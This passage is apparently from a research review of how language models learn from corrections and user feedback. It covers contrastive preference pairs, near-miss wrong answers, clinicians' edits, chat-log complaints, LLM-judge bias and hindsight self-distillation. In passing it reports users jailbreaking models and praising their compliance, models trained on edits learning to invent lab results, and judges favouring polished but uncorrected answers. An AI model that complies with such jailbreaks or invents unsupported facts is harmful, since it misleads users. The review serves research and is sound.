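*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the two answers in a pair should differ as little as possible, using several sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. In one set, GPT-4-turbo revised an answer by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the revision became the preferred answer. In another, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answer from scratch. In a third, GPT-4-turbo chose the better of two answers by Llama.

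They trained Llama on each set with DPO and with a loss of their own, APO-zero:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\big(\beta r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This loss scores the change in each answer's probability separately. Making the wrong answer less likely can lower the loss only from 0 to −0.5, so the right answer must also become more likely for the loss to approach its minimum of −1. DPO's loss can approach its minimum even if only the wrong answer becomes less likely.

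The table gives the largest gain in percentage points on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June edition and 40.5% on the August one.

| Source of the preferred answer | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's answer | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
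| GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |
| GPT-4-turbo chose between two Llama answers | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both of the first two rows, but its revisions helped while its new answers did harm. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new answers raised the scores by 2.45 and 5.05 points, so the harm evidently came from contrasting them with answers that differed in many irrelevant ways.

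The evidence that revisions work better than a choice between Llama's own answers is weaker. The result depends on the loss function. Under DPO, revisions did slightly worse on the August questions and much worse on the June ones. The figures also come from the best of 18 versions saved during each training run. On average across those versions, APO-zero with revisions gained 2.93 points on the June questions.

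These revisions were extensive. GPT-4-turbo had instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, and its revisions differed from the originals by 1,108 characters on average, compared with 1,258 between two Llama answers. In one example, it corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but also added praise for Paris as a "culinary capital". The experiment supports keeping irrelevant differences small, but doesn't show what happens when only the error changes.

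### Near misses

A one-word correction also produces a particular kind of wrong answer, one that is nearly right. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied the value of such near misses with two versions of the same base model. They fine-tuned one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they gave each option the score

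$$\log p_{\text{right}}(\text{option})-\log p_{\text{wrong}}(\text{option})$$

and picked the highest. One question asks which substance is a compound. If the first model rates "salt water" slightly above the right answer, "table salt", but the second rates it far above, the subtraction puts "table salt" first.

Hamdan and Yuret ran most of their experiments with Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Fine-tuning on right answers to 6,615 questions raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding the model trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%, and most of the benefit appeared suddenly, between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. They conclude that in this critical phase, a wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as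 a right one.

Wrong options from the same question improved accuracy the most. Wrong answers to other science questions helped less, but even unrelated phrases such as "is playing the piano" raised accuracy to about 70%, so some of the gain does not come from learning from plausible mistakes.

The near misses helped because training on right answers barely reduced the probability of tempting wrong ones. The model trained on wrong answers came to assign them a much higher probability, and right answers a lower one, although its fine-tuning included no right answers. Hamdan and Yuret argue that the base model already had the knowledge and that training on wrong answers brought it out, as penalties seem to do in mathematics. But their method can't easily generate text, and choosing among a few options is easier than composing an answer.

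Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, applied the idea to models that write out solutions. They used reinforcement learning to train one model to produce mathematical solutions that looked sound but ended in the wrong answer. In one example, their reward model scored such a solution at 3.34 and a correct one at 3.21. They then used DPO to train other models to prefer their own correct solutions to these plausible wrong ones.

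The three models had already gone through reinforcement learning. Training on plausible mistakes raised their average scores across seven benchmarks by 0.24 to 0.55 percentage points, well below the 2.03% average improvement claimed in the abstract. Training on ordinary wrong solutions lowered all three averages, by as much as 3.86 points. The paper is therefore better evidence that poor negative samples do harm than that plausible ones help much. Each pair also contained two separate solutions, so the correct one was not a minimal correction of the near miss.

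### Edits by people who know more than the model

Doctors who use AI to draft medical notes have to check the text before signing it, which makes their edits a promising source of corrections, but those edits can include information the model did not have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from one such product and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. If a doctor adds a recent laboratory result that the model had no access to, the edit may be true, but a model trained to reproduce it can learn to invent laboratory results.

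Real edits of this kind are not publicly available, so the researchers simulated them for 5,821 hospital admissions. Three small models wrote summaries of each patient's stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the doctor's summary in content and style. Fine-tuning on the edited drafts made the models' summaries more like the doctors' but less faithful to the patients' records. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the overlap in clinical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while accuracy on a five-point scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

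The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. The models still improved, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they judged the original model's summary better supported by the records than the one from the model trained on raw edits. In nine, the model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original.

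Filtering requires another judgment that can be wrong. For one model's drafts, GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians in 78% of 150 cases about whether an edit had support. When judging whether an edit would suit everyone or reflected a personal preference, it agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25. Some edits may also have looked unsupported because the public database lacked the relevant notes.

DPO would probably not solve this problem. If two notes differ only in a laboratory result that the model never saw, the pair trains the model to prefer the note that includes it. Even though a knowledgeable person has identified the error and supplied the right answer, the correction still trains the model to state results it hasn't seen, unless the developer also gives it the missing information.

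### Who writes the corrections?

Expert time is expensive. Jeong and colleagues' nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours checking 25 of the simulated edits, with three opinions on each, or 18 minutes per opinion. Writing corrections could take longer than assessing them. Misra and colleagues point out that edits people make for their own purposes cost the developer nothing extra. The same is true of corrections in chat logs. But people correct only what they notice and care about, so many errors will remain.

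Having a stronger model write the corrections is much cheaper, but its mistakes do the same concentrated damage as a user's mistaken correction. The stronger model may also introduce errors into sentences that were right, and DPO will train the assistant to favour those errors too.

An experiment by Di and colleagues shows that mislabelled pairs can lower a model's accuracy. They stopped requiring the model that wrote the rejected solutions to reach wrong answers, so some of those solutions may have been correct. After DPO on these pairs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 27.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 33.3% before training. Training with the requirement in place raised the average to 34.5%.

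Developers can spread the cost of collecting feedback by reusing it. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), an early study of ratings, free-text comments and corrected answers, crowdworkers chose a topic and a task and talked to chatbots that could search the internet. Feedback on 3-billion-parameter models also improved a 175-billion-parameter model. A correction can therefore remain useful after the model that made the mistake is replaced, although it will help a newer model less if that model already gets the answer right.

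## What users write when an answer is wrong, and whether it helps

Most users who dislike an answer write something less informative than a correction. Two studies disagree about how useful these messages are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training small models on answers rewritten to address users' complaints mostly helped with short questions but hurt performance on longer ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) found that feedback helps models fix errors, but that LLM judges often prefer the answer that still contains the error. Some of the disagreement may come from messages that express one person's taste, since acting on them can make an answer worse for everyone else.

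### Five kinds of follow-up message

Both studies use the classification from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. In the invented examples below, a user has asked which day of the week the Normandy landings began, and the assistant has answered "Thursday".

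| What the user does | Example | Cases in LMSYS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "What weekday was 6 June 1944?" | 37 |
| Corrects the answer | "No, it was a Tuesday" | 18 |
| Objects without correcting | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praises the answer | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Corrections therefore appeared in at most 8% of the conversations. Users most often reacted by rephrasing their request without saying that the first answer was wrong, so a developer can recognize this reaction only by comparing the two requests. The category for clarification requests also includes requests for something the answer left out, such as a label on a chart. A second annotator who reread the first 100 conversations agreed fairly well about which messages were feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance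 and 1 is perfect agreement.

Users also let many errors pass. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at 100 conversations from a 2019 dataset in which other researchers had marked 48 errors, and found only 11 cases of feedback. Even if each case concerned a different error, users didn't comment on the other 37.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 74 conversations from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, where people used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their chats.

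| User's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of the feedback in later messages was negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS percentages are higher than they would be for typical chats because those conversations were already known to contain feedback. The WildChat sample was random but small. Conversations may also run long because the user hasn't yet got what they wanted.

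People who use AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also complain often. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a keyword search of 16,000 agent sessions and found explicit signs of an error in 38.7% of those with more than one user message. About 7,000 of the corrections concerned lost context, 2,100 a wrong approach, 1,900 the format, 714 ignored instructions and 316 invented content. Invented content may have been rarer than the other faults, or users may have noticed it less often. They can easily tell when an agent has forgotten what they said, but they may need outside knowledge to spot an invented fact.

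Other research has also found that explicit corrections are scarce. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes two earlier projects that looked for training data in chat logs. One found that most of the usable material came from short retries and terse follow-ups, and the other found that only a minority of messages contained explicit corrections.

Praise is not a reliable sign of a good answer either. Liu and colleagues found that many of the praised LMSYS answers came from conversations in which users tried to get a model to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as before other messages.

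### Training on what users complained about

To collect enough complaints for training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the user messages in whole conversations, using definitions and examples of each kind of feedback. Compared with human labels, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of its feedback labels were correct. When it also had to separate complaints from praise, only 30% of its complaint labels were correct. The training data therefore probably included many ordinary requests mislabelled as complaints.

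The researchers took responses that seemed to have drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one based on the user's request alone and the other based on the request, the original response and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements of one kind or the other, paired with the original requests.

GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions averaging 92 tokens, while WildBench has real users' requests averaging 499 tokens. The benchmarks use different scales, but a higher score is better on both.

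| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, before training | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, before training | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.09 | 6.53 | 6.68 | 26.0 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 | 26.0 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 3.09 | 5.87 | 5.86 | −19.01 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
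| Mistral, WildChat | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 | −19.01 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint improved three of the four MT-Bench scores and left the other almost unchanged. It lowered all four WildBench scores, and Vicuna ended up worse than before training. Complaints also didn't help in choosing which requests to train on, at least for WildBench. In every WildBench comparison, training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests worked slightly better than training on its answers to requests that had drawn complaints.

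Most of Mistral's improvement evidently came from imitating GPT-4o-mini. Training with KTO, which used only whether the feedback was positive or negative, helped Mistral much less and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score. Praise added little in a 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 8,448 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's in 78% of comparisons, but the figure was 75% after training on the same number of randomly chosen answers.

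Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already give clear instructions, and that teaching a model to guess unstated wishes may make it follow such instructions less closely. Their training data makes this plausible. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should be vegan, GPT-4o-mini writes a vegan recipe, but the training example pairs that recipe with the original request, which didn't mention vegan food. The model learns to add a restriction it could not have known about, much as the models trained on doctors' edits learned to add facts missing from their inputs.

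### Planted errors and real complaints

In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked whether feedback only looks unhelpful because of how researchers score the results. They needed to know exactly what was wrong with each answer, so they had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, plant one of four kinds of error in answers by OpenAI's o3:

- **Reversed cause.** High inflation made the central bank raise interest rates, but the altered answer says that raising rates caused the inflation.
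- **Missing detail.** A database command that should delete inactive users loses the condition that limits it to them, so it deletes everyone.
- **Swapped name.** A programming answer tells the user to import the wrong library.
- **Reversed logic.** An installation that should go ahead only for administrators goes ahead only for everyone else.

Instructions for fixing the error helped both revising models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B gained far more. Its success rate rose from 42.7% without feedback to 77.9% with it, according to the paper's text, though the tables give slightly higher figures. It gained most on swapped names, rising from 47.4% to 83.1%.

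Bare objections such as "Makes no sense" helped slightly on average, but not with every kind of error. When an answer had cause and effect reversed, the larger model's success rate fell from 84.8% to 79.6% after these messages. This could easily be chance, since there were only about 100 answers of each kind. A model may also sometimes change the wrong part when it has no hint about where the error is.

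The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They left out praise and used a model to remove complaints that wouldn't apply to other users. With feedback, the share of complaints that the revision resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

### How a corrected answer can lose

The usual way to test whether feedback helps is to show an LLM judge two revisions, one made with the feedback and one without, and ask which is better. The judge in this experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the conversation up to the user's request and the two revisions, but not the complaint. On the real conversations, it preferred the larger model's revision without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one with feedback 32.5% of the time. These preferences could be correct, because both revisions may have fixed the problem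 and the one without feedback may have been better written.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not.

| Problem and revising model | Cases | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the unfixed answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, larger model | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted error, smaller model | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
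| Real complaint, larger model | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaint, smaller model | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

In the third row, the judge chose the fixed answer 73 times and the unfixed one 135 times. A researcher who counted only these choices would conclude that feedback had made the answers worse, even though it had resolved all of these complaints. If a developer turned the judge's choices into DPO pairs and dropped the ties, 65% of the pairs would train the model to favour the unfixed answer.

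The paper suggests that models have trouble judging errors they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could correct without help, but 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to correct. The researchers speculate that users may supply information the models lack.

However, another of their results points to a simpler explanation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared o3's original answers with the altered copies, it preferred the originals 96.6 to 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of error. It therefore missed at most a few dozen of the planted errors, yet it failed to choose the fixed answer in 93 of the 205 cases in the table's first row. It could usually recognize an error when nothing else differed between the answers, so one-word corrections have the same advantage for a judge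 as for DPO.

Separate revisions also differ in style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model classify the changes and found that feedback led to more improvements in content and fewer in style. They also had Gemini 3 Flash revise its unfixed answers a second time. The judge preferred the second revisions made without feedback to those made with it, by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose that revision just 34.2% of the time, evidently because an extra round of polishing influenced it more than the correction did.

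The bias may depend on the model that writes the revisions. In a smaller test with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the fixed answer in 95.2% of such cases. Feedback raised that model's success rate only from 48.5% to 54.7%.

### Does judge bias explain the earlier result?

Before training any models, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare replacement answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the user's complaint. On LMSYS, the answers that used the complaint won 48% of comparisons when the reward model was shown the complaint, but only 19% when it wasn't. On WildChat, they won 44% and 9%. Without the complaint, an evaluator can easily treat a change the user requested as a fault.

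But judge bias doesn't readily explain the training results. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions, yet the models trained on complaints mostly gained on MT-Bench and lost on the other. If the judge had undervalued corrections, the MT-Bench scores should have fallen too.

The two studies also compared feedback with different alternatives. The 2026 experiment gave a model a faulty answer to revise, while the earlier study let GPT-4o-mini answer the request without seeing the original response. On LMSYS, these new answers beat the originals 81% of the time, even when the reward model took the complaint into account. A complaint about an older model's mistake is of little use to a better model that wouldn't have made it.

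The newer study also tested only revision, where the model can read the user's complaint. It predicts that feedback will help in training too, but a trained model has to apply what it learned to requests from people who haven't complained.

The results for real conversations also rest on a weak check. An LLM judge decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its decisions agreed closely with human annotators' on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). Kappa is

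$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Suppose that the annotators and the judge each considered 80% of complaints resolved. They would agree 68% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.24 would mean agreement on 76% of cases and 0.81 would mean agreement on 94%.

The judge chose the fixed answer in only 34% of real cases, but this figure is especially vulnerable to error because each case requires correctly deciding both that one revision resolved the complaint and that the other did not. The figures for planted errors are more reliable and show a less severe bias, although the judge still failed to choose the fixed answer in nearly half of the larger model's cases.

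### General errors and personal taste

The filter used in the 2026 study, which kept 47.9% of the real feedback, matters more in training than in revision. If a user wants a pasta recipe made vegan, revising it for that user is right. But if only 5% of people who ask for pasta want a vegan recipe, training the model to give one to everybody imposes a restriction the other 95% didn't ask for. If the recipe had said to boil fresh pasta for 40 minutes, training the model to give the correct time would help everyone who asks.

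The five kinds of feedback don't capture this difference. A user who writes "It should be vegan" points out a fault and how to fix it, so the message counts as a correction, just like "No, it was a Tuesday." Corrections seem to be the most useful kind of feedback for training.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, separate the two by referring back to the original request. They first split each message into individual points. If $\mathcal V(x)$ is the set of fully valid responses to request $x$, and $\mathcal V(x;c)$ is the subset that also satisfies point $c$, then

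$$c \text{ is }\begin{cases}\text{a required fix} & \text{if } \mathcal V(x;c)=\mathcal V(x),\\ \text{an optional refinement} & \text{if } \varnothing\ne\mathcal V(x;c)\subsetneq\mathcal V(x).\end{cases}$$

A valid answer about the landings must give the right day, so "it was a Tuesday" is a required fix. Many valid pasta recipes contain meat or cheese, so "it should be vegan" is an optional refinement. But if the user had asked for a vegan recipe and got one with bacon, the same words would be a required fix. Vague, unrelated and conflicting points go into a third group, which the method doesn't train on.

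In feedback drawn from WildChat, Qwen3-8B classed 19.4% of the points as required fixes, 42.9% as optional refinements and 37.7% as unusable. The share of required fixes, which apply to everyone, is well below the 47.9% in the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that study had already removed praise and classified whole pieces of feedback with a different model and different instructions.

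Li and colleagues trained one add-on module on the required fixes and a second to decide whether a refinement would suit a new request. Using a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, they compared this method with two simpler versions on three benchmarks. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, AlpacaEval 2.0 has an LLM judge compare answers, and MemoryBench tests learning from simulated users.

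| Treatment of optional refinements | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied only where they seem to fit | 53.22 | 69.71 | 66.35 |
| Trained as default behaviour | 51.05 | 67.62 | 64.61 |
| Ignored | 51.42 | 67.28 | 64.27 |

Applying refinements selectively worked best on all three tests. Training the model to apply them by default worked about as well as ignoring them, so the comparison doesn't show that one user's preferences made answers noticeably worse for others. These tests may miss that harm, since a general benchmark is unlikely to detect a change such as pasta recipes becoming vegan by default. The selective version also had an extra chance to revise its answers, which it used on 12 to 13% of the IFEval and AlpacaEval questions.

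Among the models trained on real feedback, the required fixes alone raised the IFEval score by 1.36 points and the AlpacaEval score by 0.45. These gains are small, but the judge's preference for polished answers affects the IFEval result less, because programs can check whether answers follow its instructions.

### Simulated complaints are clearer than real ones

Li and colleagues also checked whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, was specific and told the model what to change. Feedback from simulated users met all four conditions on 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. When the researchers matched the kinds of task, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%.

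*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found other differences between simulated and real users. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models instructed to play users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave much more praise and volunteered more about themselves. A model trained on real users' messages gave a mix of feedback closer to that of real users.

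This is also a reason for caution about the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model for short, casual, "slightly lazy" feedback, like something a real user might type. But the same model had planted the errors, so the feedback was always about a real fault, whereas real users sometimes complain about a sentence that was right. For example, a user who wrongly insists that the Normandy landings began on Monday the 5th is making a specific claim that would apply to everyone who asks, and the filter could reject it only if the filtering model had the correct date.

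## Turning a user's follow-up message into a correction of single words

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model directly on a user's follow-up message, without converting it into a score or writing a corrected answer. Given the message, the model recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its earlier answer. Training then makes a word less likely if its probability fell and more likely if it rose. Small open models trained this way on real conversations mostly did slightly better on standard tests, though two models did worse when other researchers tried the method. The method has no way to check whether the user was right, so a mistaken objection can teach the model the user's mistake.

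### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Models can often repair an answer after a complaint, but the improvement disappears when the conversation ends. To make it last, the method compares two probabilities for every token of the original answer. Let $x$ be the conversation up to the user's request, $y$ the answer and $o$ the user's next message. When the model writes the answer, it gives token $y_i$ a probability $p_i$. The researchers then add $o$ to the prompt as a "future user message", with an instruction to use it as a guide, and the same model calculates a second probability, $q_i$, for the same token. They call the model with this extra text the hindsight policy. The token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio:

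$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Training on live conversations repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a request and stores the probability of each token.
2. The user replies. If the user leaves instead, the model learns nothing from that answer.
3. The model reads the reply and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer, without writing a new one.
4. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, by an amount proportional to the advantage.

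The update has the same form as the policy gradient, except that each token has its own multiplier:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_i.$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues also express the method as a loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big).$$

The KL divergence compares the model's ordinary next-token predictions with its hindsight predictions. The bar means that training holds the hindsight predictions fixed, so the ordinary predictions move towards them. Training one model to imitate another's probabilities is called distillation, and this is self-distillation because the model imitates a better-informed version of itself. If the model wrote the answers, both forms give the same update on average. The experiments used the token-by-token form because it is simpler.

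### Penalising a comma

In the paper's main example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The paper shows the advantages as colours, not numbers, so the probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability before | Probability in hindsight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
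| The comma | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.4 |
| "water" | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.05 |

Nearly all of the correction applies to the comma, because the answer should have stopped before it. The word "water" receives little correction because the model calculates its probability given "YES" and the comma, and "water" is a natural continuation of that text.

A thumbs-down would also penalise "YES", the correct word. With the multiplier of −0.8 and the factor $1-p$ from the Normandy example, the push on a token's own score is −0.32 for "YES" and −0.56 for the comma. Much of the probability that "YES" loses would probably go to "NO". With the advantages in the table, the pushes are +0.04 for "YES" and −2.4 for the comma.

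The loss compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it can also raise the probability of a word that the answer didn't contain. Suppose a model wrote that the Normandy landings began on a Thursday. The table gives invented probabilities for the weekday, with the advantages in brackets.

| What the model has read | "Thursday" | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 0.40 | 0.30 |
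| "That's wrong" | 0.30 (−0.3) | 0.33 (+0.1) |
| "It was Tuesday, not Thursday" | 0.01 (−3.7) | 0.95 (+1.2) |

The full correction produces a much larger update than the bare complaint, and the update includes the right day. The probability of "Eisenhower" hardly changes in either case, so the model's answer about who was in command stays nearly the same. Song and colleagues instead have the model use written feedback to write a second answer, then train on that answer. Rescoring avoids the extra work of generating a second answer and any unrelated changes that answer might contain.

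Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues developed the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) for feedback from programs, such as error messages. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n and was then given the comment "Don't include n." The rescoring penalised only a few tokens around the mistake, although the comment contained no corrected code. On competitive programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Unlike an error message from a failed test, a user's message may not be reliable evidence that something went wrong.

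### Results on real conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat conversations with signs of feedback. About 14,000 of its conversations had at least one follow-up message, which gave around 50,000 exchanges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models being trained rescored text they hadn't written. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the update a biased approximation of training on a model's own answers.

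Each model was tested before and after training. The ArenaHard-v2 benchmark provided the hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding, and the creative writing tasks. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
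| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. The other models mostly improved by less. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use LLM judges, which can rate a polished answer above a correct one. IFEval and MMLU-Pro don't depend on such ratings, and no model gained more than 1.3 points on either. Qwen3-8B's gain on IFEval is about six more successes out of 541 prompts, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

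Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the stored answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9 and its IFEval score to 73.2, so the improvement didn't come from copying those answers. But the researchers didn't report a version trained with the follow-up messages shuffled between conversations, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on what users wrote.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen at random from WildChat. The model gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, but lost 0.6 on the hard prompts. Selecting conversations with feedback therefore helped, though training on random ones did little harm.

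When Li and colleagues tested the method as a comparison for their own, it lowered the models' scores. After training on 15,000 examples of real feedback derived from WildChat, Qwen3-8B fell from 82.55 to 79.82 on IFEval, from 44.51 to 41.76 on AlpacaEval and from 62.32 to 60.47 on MMLU-Pro. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model also did worse on all three. Li and colleagues kept the original learning rate but used a different sample of conversations and trained only a small add-on module, so this isn't an exact replication. Their five runs with Qwen3-8B had a standard deviation of 0.91 points on IFEval, almost as large as the 1.1-point gain that Kleine Buening and colleagues reported. It is therefore still uncertain whether training on real conversations with this method improves a model.

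### A correction the model can't use

The hindsight policy has the user's message but no more knowledge or ability than the model in training. If the model doesn't understand a correction, its probabilities barely change and it learns little. If it understands only that something is wrong, it may penalise the wrong words. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that this is why smaller or less thoroughly trained models had weaker results. Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains on programming problems grew with model size. But size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-4B gained more than Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval.

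*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a related method in which a model reviews its own failed attempts and writes itself hints. About a third of the hints were wrong or empty. The method works best for errors that are easy to recognise afterwards, such as an incorrectly written command or a repeated request. A follow-up message gives the model more information than its own review does, but the model still has to connect the message to the right part of the answer.

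### Learning one person's style

The method can also adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play a user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners, and trained Qwen3-4B on the user's replies. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. These results matched or beat those of the original model with the user's preferences written into its prompt. When the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 exchanges, the model's style soon reversed as well.

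In a longer experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three preferences in turn, over 500 exchanges each, and retained the earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users. One simulated user disliked filler praise such as "Good question", so the method can make a model less flattering if the user wants that.

These results concern only style. The simulated users commented only on their stated preferences, and the judges had instructions to ignore factual accuracy. Fast learning also has a drawback, because a user who wants unsafe or misleading answers might change a personal model just as quickly.

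The problem with the vegan recipe would recur in any model shared by many users. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks the model to rewrite an email in a formal tone, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" get large negative advantages. Training a shared model to avoid these words would suit only people who want formal emails.

### When the next message is about something else

Many follow-up messages contain no feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. Excluding opening requests, about 55% of messages made a new request, 36% tried the same request again with some feedback, 7% repeated it without feedback and 2% expressed satisfaction. A method that learned from every follow-up message would therefore learn mostly from new requests.

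Kleine Buening and colleagues examined 24 exchanges to measure the advantages in such cases. In one, the model had written an email to a teammate and the user then asked for 27 × 4. The advantages were close to zero throughout the email, so the update would hardly have changed the model. Occasionally an unrelated message produced small positive advantages, particularly on tokens the model had been unsure about.

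This is usually harmless, and much more sensible than counting every missing heart reaction as disapproval. But a user may move on because they didn't notice an error. If the model wrongly wrote "Thursday" when it was unsure of the day, and the user then asks about the weather that day, the model could become slightly more likely to write the wrong weekday.

### Rewriting the answer instead

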